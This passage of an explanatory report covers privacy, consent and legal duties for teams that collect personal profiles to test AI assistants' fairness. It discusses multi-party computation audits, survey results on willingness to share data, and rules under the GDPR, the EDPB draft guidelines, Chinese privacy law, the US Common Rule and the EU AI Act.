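Another project collected ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, countries that most of the studies above barely cover. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) says the team decided not to publish them. The histories cover several years and include each person's age, gender and country, and a combination of life events could identify someone even without a name. The volunteers had also agreed to research, but not to publication. Even this group isn't representative of its four countries. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*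 (2026), which uses the same volunteers, describes them as a convenience sample, meaning people who were available and willing, not balanced by age, gender, education or place of residence.

Recruiting more people eases part of the conflict. With 300 volunteers, each of the 60 combinations could contain five people, which would help hide a cleaner from someone who knows she took part. But a larger study doesn't make elderly cleaners more common in the city, so their full profiles remain risky to publish.

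A team that publishes only group results should set a minimum group size, because the average for a group with only one cleaner would reveal that cleaner's score. If the team also adds noise to the results, it needs far more people. He and colleagues cite research that found differential privacy gave reliable fairness measurements with 1,000 people at an ε of about 0.5, but needed more than 5,000 at about 0.05.

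### Would people share sensitive data for a fairness audit?

Multi-party computation offers a way to compare groups without adding noise. Two or more organisations calculate a result together while none of them sees the others' data. He and colleagues describe a version for checking whether hiring software treats ethnic groups equally. Let x be a code for an applicant's group and r a secret random number. A trusted third party splits x into two pieces:

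c₁ = x + r and c₂ = x − r

The third party keeps one piece and the hiring company gets the other. If x is 1 and r is 37, the pieces are 38 and −36, and neither alone reveals the group. Their average, (c₁ + c₂)/2, is x. Special software uses that average without showing it to either organisation, and reports only the difference between the groups' average outcomes, such as the share of applicants invited to interview.

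The method's protection is incomplete. In the version described, applicants submit their details through the third party's service, so they have to trust it not to keep the original details. The method also hides only what goes into the calculation, so someone may be able to work out personal information from the result. If a group has one member, the group's average reveals that person's outcome.

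He and colleagues showed job seekers pictures explaining the idea, checked that they had understood it, and asked them to choose between hypothetical versions of an audit. Participants also rated each feature, and the researchers converted the ratings to a 0 to 100 scale. The resulting scores are average levels of acceptance, not percentages of people who would take part.

| Feature of the audit | Average acceptance |
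| --- | --- |
| No payment | 40.3 |
| $1 gift card | 58.9 |
| $5 gift card | 79.9 |
| Anonymised and encrypted data | 76.2 |
| The same, with the data also split between organisations | 86.5 |
| A research centre stores the data | 76.9 |
| A commercial company stores the data | 56.7 |
| Demographic details only | 66.7 |
| Demographic details, qualifications and hiring decisions | 75.3 |

Surprisingly, participants were more willing to share a fuller set of information than demographic details alone. He and colleagues suggest that people felt the extra data would be more useful for fairness. Another possible reason is that job seekers are used to sending employers their qualifications.

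When participants ranked the features directly, they put privacy protection first and payment last, but when they chose between complete audits, payment had the most influence. Since 39% of them were also unemployed, there is a real risk here that payment becomes pressure, as discussed earlier.

Non-white participants were more accepting than white participants of basic anonymisation and encryption (80.2 against 73.6) and of storage by a commercial company (60.9 against 54.0). This is some evidence that ethnic minorities are scarce in many samples because researchers don't reach them, not because they refuse. People aged 45 or older were also more accepting of unpaid audits than younger people. But only seven of the 795 participants were 65 or older, so the survey provides almost no evidence about pensioners.

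Nobody in the survey shared sensitive data for an audit. If as many people drop out between agreeing and donating in real audits as did in the data donation study, the final sample could be much smaller and less varied than these ratings suggest.

The method would also solve only part of the problem for personalised assistants. A benchmark team could use it to compare scores by ethnicity, which an assistant seldom needs. But the method couldn't hide age, profession or income in a test like PDR-Bench, because the assistant needs those facts to answer.

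## What does the law require of those who collect profiles?

A team has to record its volunteers' ages, jobs and incomes, and perhaps their illnesses, to find out whether an assistant serves everyone equally well. The team's legal duties depend on where it and the volunteers are.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers teams based in the EU and teams elsewhere that offer services to people there or monitor their behaviour. The UK, where the vet from Leeds lives, has its own version. China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, is the most relevant law for a project like PDR-Bench, whose volunteers described themselves in Chinese. The United States has no general privacy law of this kind, but its Common Rule protects people in studies that federal agencies carry out or fund. The EU's AI Act adds duties for certain kinds of AI system.

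### Deciding whether a profile is anonymous

The GDPR applies only to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. A team that anonymises its profiles well enough to meet the legal test for anonymity can publish them without further duties under the GDPR.

The team has to consider all the means that it or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify the volunteer. Which means are reasonably likely depends on the cost, the time needed and the technology available, according to the text reproduced by Lexploria, a legal research site. The text gives "singling out" as one such means, which is distinguishing one person from everyone else, even without learning their name.

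In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that whether data counts as personal can depend on who holds it. The case, *EDPS v SRB*, followed the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, had invited shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. Several people complained to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, that the SRB had not told them about Deloitte.

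The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) says that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for everyone. If Deloitte had no realistic way of identifying the people who commented, their comments could be personal data for the Single Resolution Board but not for Deloitte. The Court was interpreting the privacy law for EU institutions, but that law defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

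The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), through which the EU's national regulators agree on common guidance, has since explained how this works in practice in its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). Suppose a team in Munich keeps a list showing that "User 7" is the vet, and sends his persona, without his name, to an AI company. The persona is personal data for both of them if the company only carries out the team's instructions, because otherwise the team could avoid its duties by outsourcing the work. If the company decides for itself how to use the persona, its status for the company depends on whether the company could identify the vet, which it often could with a detailed persona and a web search tool.

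The guidelines contain three criteria for testing a dataset:

| Criterion | The data pass if | How the vet's profile could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Record Isolation | No combination of details in the data is unique to one person | He is the only vet among the volunteers |
| No Linkage | Nobody can connect a record with other information about the same person | His surgery's website mentions his age, home town and malamute |
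| No Inference | Nobody can use the data to draw a conclusion about a particular person that could affect that person and isn't just general knowledge | Messages about painkillers for spaniels reveal an occupation that the team had deleted |

Data that pass all three criteria are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the team has to investigate further. Almost any collection of 25 long profiles will fail the first criterion, so the team will have to check whether someone could use a unique record to identify the person it describes.

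The EDPB also says that the chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero, for every person in the dataset. One identifiable volunteer is enough to bring the whole file under the GDPR, unless the team handles that record separately. The EDPB doesn't count a contract that forbids re-identification as a legal prohibition, so a licence like StreamProfileBench's can support technical protections but can't replace them. It also advises against assuming that nobody would be motivated to identify volunteers, and expects AI agents to make searches faster and cheaper.

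Friends and colleagues are among the people who might identify a volunteer. In one of the EDPB's examples, a research institute can disregard the patients' friends and colleagues because it keeps its table of patient data on a secure system, and the table is very unlikely to reach anyone who knows the patients. A team that posts profiles on an open website can't make that argument.

The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation are still a draft, with public consultation ending on 30 October 2026 (Inside Privacy, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation*, 2026). The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they show how regulators are likely to apply the law.

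A trained model may also contain personal data. In an opinion on AI models, the EDPB (2024) treats a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the chances of extracting a person's data directly from the model and of obtaining it through queries, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case. A developer that has trained a model on the vet's profile therefore can't assume that deleting the original file ends its duties, especially since unlearning is unreliable.

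### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU technology law. According to Millendorf in *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, information would not be personal for an organisation that could not itself identify the person, even if someone who might later receive the information could.

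Under *EDPS v SRB*, as the EDPB reads it, a team must treat data as personal if it is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who can identify the volunteers. This requirement would have mattered for published profiles.

The change has not become law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the EU's member states opposed it from February 2026 and kept the existing definition in the negotiating position they agreed in October. They propose adding rules on pseudonymisation instead. The European Parliament has to settle its own position before final negotiations can begin. Its talks have paused because of a split in the largest political group, according to *Digital Omnibus*, an article dated 7 December 2026 from the Swedish employers' organisation Svenskt Näringsliv. Until Parliament and the member states agree, teams have to follow the current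 definition.

### Having a legal basis

Under the GDPR, a team needs one of six legal bases to use personal data. Three are realistic for research on profiles: the volunteer can consent, a public university may be able to rely on its public task, and a company may be able to show that its legitimate interests outweigh the effect on the volunteer. A team that relies on consent must be able to prove that the volunteer gave it, and silence or a pre-ticked box doesn't count.

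The GDPR prohibits the use of health data unless an exception applies. Baker Botts' *EDPB Issues Draft Guidelines for Use of Personal Data for Scientific Research* explains that the exceptions for research include explicit consent, a specific provision of EU or national law, and the person having clearly made the information public. Debts are not on the GDPR's list of specially protected data, although many people would rather disclose a minor health problem than a debt. But the Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that details count as specially protected if they indirectly reveal information on that list, so a debt to a fertility clinic would probably qualify.

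The rules are more flexible for researchers. In a factsheet on draft guidelines from April 2026, the EDPB (2026) explains that regulators presume scientific research to be compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data. The new project still needs a legal basis and safeguards. The draft guidelines also accept broad consent.

Companies can use these provisions too. Hogan Lovells, a law firm, notes in its summary of the guidelines that commercially funded work can count as scientific research, but pure market analysis can't. A company would have a good case if it published a careful study of whether assistants advise older people badly, but not if it studied the same profiles only to sell more subscriptions.

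Chinese law relies more heavily on consent. It has no equivalent of legitimate interests and no general exception for research. A team needs separate consent, distinct from any general agreement, for each of these steps:

- using sensitive information
- giving the profile to another organisation that will decide for itself how to use it
- publishing the profile
- sending the profile abroad

Information is sensitive if its leak or misuse could easily harm a person's dignity, safety or property. The law's examples include health, financial accounts, movements, and all information about children under 14. Debts aren't named, but the list is open-ended, so a cautious team would treat them as sensitive. The team must also explain why it needs sensitive information and how using it could affect the volunteer, and assess the risks beforehand. A parent has to consent for a child under 14, which could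 matter for a profile that describes someone's young daughter.

Sending profiles to foreign AI companies can also require official formalities. Rules from 2024 exempt many small transfers of ordinary information, but generally not of sensitive information. A team with only 25 volunteers could therefore need a standard contract or certification before sending a medical history to an American service.

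These duties end if the information is anonymous, which in Chinese law means that it can't identify a specific person and can't be restored to a form that does. Without PDR-Bench's consent form and the date of its anonymisation, outsiders can't tell which consents the law required or which the volunteers gave.

### Telling volunteers who will receive the data

A European team must tell volunteers who it is, why it wants their data, how long it will keep the data and who will receive it. The SRB argued that it didn't have to mention Deloitte if the comments were anonymous to Deloitte. The Court of Justice rejected this because the duty to inform people arises when an organisation collects their data and depends on whether that organisation can identify them.

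A team that knows who its volunteers are therefore can't leave the AI companies off the form just because it will remove names before testing. But the GDPR lets it list categories of recipient, such as "providers of AI models", instead of naming each company. Sending personal data outside the EU also requires an approved legal arrangement.

The team must also be honest about anonymity. The EDPB warns against describing data as "anonymous" or "de-identified" if people remain identifiable. Removing details from a profile is itself a use of personal data, so the team needs a legal basis for this step and should explain it to volunteers.

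Relatives described in a profile also have rights. A team that obtains data about someone from another person must normally inform the person the data describes, but there is an exception for research if informing them would take disproportionate effort. Describing relatives only in general terms, as suggested earlier, avoids the problem.

### Stopping and erasing

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier use unlawful, but the team must stop relying on the consent and erase the data unless it has another legal basis for keeping them.

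The right to erasure has an exception for cases where erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one volunteer's profile from a benchmark is unlikely to make research impossible, though a team might argue that it needs to keep a restricted copy to check published results. The exception is a weak justification for leaving the profile on a public website.

If the team has already published the profile, it must take reasonable steps, given the cost and available technology, to tell other organisations using it that the volunteer wants copies and links removed. The law does not require the team to guarantee that it will recover every copy.

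Volunteers in China can also withdraw consent, and the organisation should then delete their information without waiting for a separate request. If deletion is technically hard, the organisation must stop using the information except to store and protect it. It is unclear how this would apply to a model trained on a profile, because a developer can't easily store what the model has learned without using it.

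Participants in research under the Common Rule can leave at any time without penalty. But the rule gives them no general right to have researchers delete information already collected, so an American volunteer should check whether the consent form promises deletion.

### Extra duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has its own consent rule for testing high-risk systems in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation before it goes on the market. High-risk systems include software for choosing job applicants, marking exams or assessing whether people can repay a loan.

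Before such a test, participants must learn its purpose, conditions, duration and possible inconvenience, and how to ask the provider to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. They can leave without giving a reason and demand the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. The provider must date and document their consent and give them a copy. A limited exception applies to law enforcement, where asking for consent could prevent the test.

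The consent rule applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it would rarely cover the tests described so far. Marathon plans and holiday itineraries aren't high-risk uses, and giving stored profiles to ten assistants on a server isn't a real-world test in the Act's sense. The rule could apply if a bank tested an assistant that used real customers' profiles to assess their credit.

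The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must suit the people on whom the provider intends to use the system, and the provider must look for biases that could cause discrimination. The Act sets no minimum number of people, but a provider who tested a credit system on 25 volunteers would struggle to show that it worked for every income group, for the statistical reasons given in the previous section.

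These quality rules don't apply yet. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that the EU's institutions reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 that changed the timetable. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) reports that Parliament approved the measures in June. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A general assistant doesn't become high-risk just because it has a memory. But if a system profiles people in one of the listed areas, such as hiring, its provider can't avoid the rules by arguing that the system plays only a minor role.

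### When is ethics review compulsory?

Whether American researchers need an ethics review often depends on who pays for the study. The Common Rule applies to research involving people that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. Under the rule, research means a systematic investigation designed to produce generalisable knowledge. A study involves people if the researchers interact with them or use private information from which the researchers could readily identify someone.

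A federally funded team that asked volunteers to fill in a form like PDR-Bench's would meet both definitions. It might avoid a full review, because many surveys and interviews with adults are exempt. But a review board would have to check at least the privacy protections if the team recorded answers in an identifiable form and disclosing them could harm someone's finances, job or reputation, as answers about debts or illnesses clearly could.

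Researchers who later download profiles without names may not need a board's review. Their work usually doesn't count as research on people under the rule if they can't readily identify anyone and never contact the volunteers. This makes the profiles easier to reuse, but a board may never consider the risks of combining or altering them.

Much company research falls outside the Common Rule because the company pays for it. Some also falls outside because it aims to improve a product rather than produce general knowledge. But a company needs review if it takes federal research money, and separate rules cover clinical studies of drugs and medical devices. Maryland extends the federal protections to all research on people in the state. Many universities also choose to review privately funded studies, and a company can hire an independent board, but no federal rule requires it to do so for an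 ordinary chatbot test.

As written, China's rules on ethics review go further than the GDPR, which doesn't generally require approval from an ethics committee. China's trial measures, in force since December 2023, cover research on people and research that uses personal information, and they make companies as well as universities responsible for ethics review. In Europe, requirements for ethics approval come from national laws, universities and funders, so they vary from place to place.

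### One form in three countries

If the vet moved to Munich, Hangzhou or Chicago and gave a local university team the same form, including his medical history and debts, the team's main legal duties would be as follows.

| Question | Munich, under the GDPR | Hangzhou, under Chinese privacy law | Chicago, under the Common Rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Do the rules apply? | Yes, while he is identifiable by means reasonably likely to be used | Yes, until nobody can identify him or restore the information | Yes, if the study has federal support; otherwise often only by university policy |
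| Medical history | A legal basis and an exception for health data, such as explicit consent | Separate consent, a specific purpose, a real need and strict protection | No separate category, but the sensitivity affects the review |
| Debts | An ordinary legal basis, unless they reveal an illness | Separate consent is the safest course | Possible financial harm makes a full exemption less likely |
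| Sending the form to an AI company | Tell him about recipients when collecting the form | Separate consent if the company decides how to use it, and again if it goes abroad | Explain how the team will protect confidentiality |
| Publishing the profile | A legal basis, unless it is truly anonymous | Separate consent, unless it is truly anonymous | Tell him whether others may reuse the data without his identifiers |
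| A change of mind | Stop and erase, with a narrow research exception | Stop and delete | He can leave, but may not be able to have earlier answers deleted |
| Ethics review | Depends on national law, the university and the funder | Required for research on people, under the 2023 measures | Required if the rule applies, though possibly in a limited form |

An American team may have other duties, since some states protect consumers' health data and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that break their privacy promises. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, mostly covers health providers and insurers, so it generally wouldn't protect a medical history that the vet typed into a researcher's form.

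### Too strict or too weak?

Many researchers see the European rules as an obstacle. DLA Piper's *EDPB Guidelines on Scientific Research* (2026) reports that people in the life sciences often experience data protection as a constraint. Countries also interpret the same regulation differently, which CIPL's *Response by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership* (2026) describes as a persistent problem. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) argues that regulators have stretched the GDPR into a "law of everything" and would read any new exemptions narrowly.

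This could hinder research on fairness. A team that avoids asking about health or ethnicity because it fears the legal work can't find out whether an assistant fails ill people or minorities. The AI Act partly addresses this by allowing providers to use specially protected data to detect and correct bias if strictly necessary.

Privacy advocates worry more about what the law leaves open. *Between nuance and caution* warns that *EDPS v SRB* could encourage an overly formal definition of personal data that plays down the harm of singling people out for profiling. A company can treat the vet differently because of his debts without knowing his name. The member states' October position would permit some use of sensitive data to train models, subject to safeguards. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, argues that this position would create huge loopholes for AI companies.

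The complaint that the law obstructs research seems overstated for a small project with willing volunteers. A team already talking to 25 people can ask each for explicit consent, list the companies involved and record their answers. The rules are a much heavier burden on someone who wants to combine thousands of old records whose subjects are hard to contact. It is fairer to complain that the law is uncertain, because both sets of EDPB guidelines appeared only in 2026, as consultation drafts, and the Omnibus is unfinished.

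The gaps in the law are harder to excuse. If the vet's debts became public, he would face the same harm whether a federal agency or a private company had paid for the study, but only the federally funded study would automatically come under the Common Rule.
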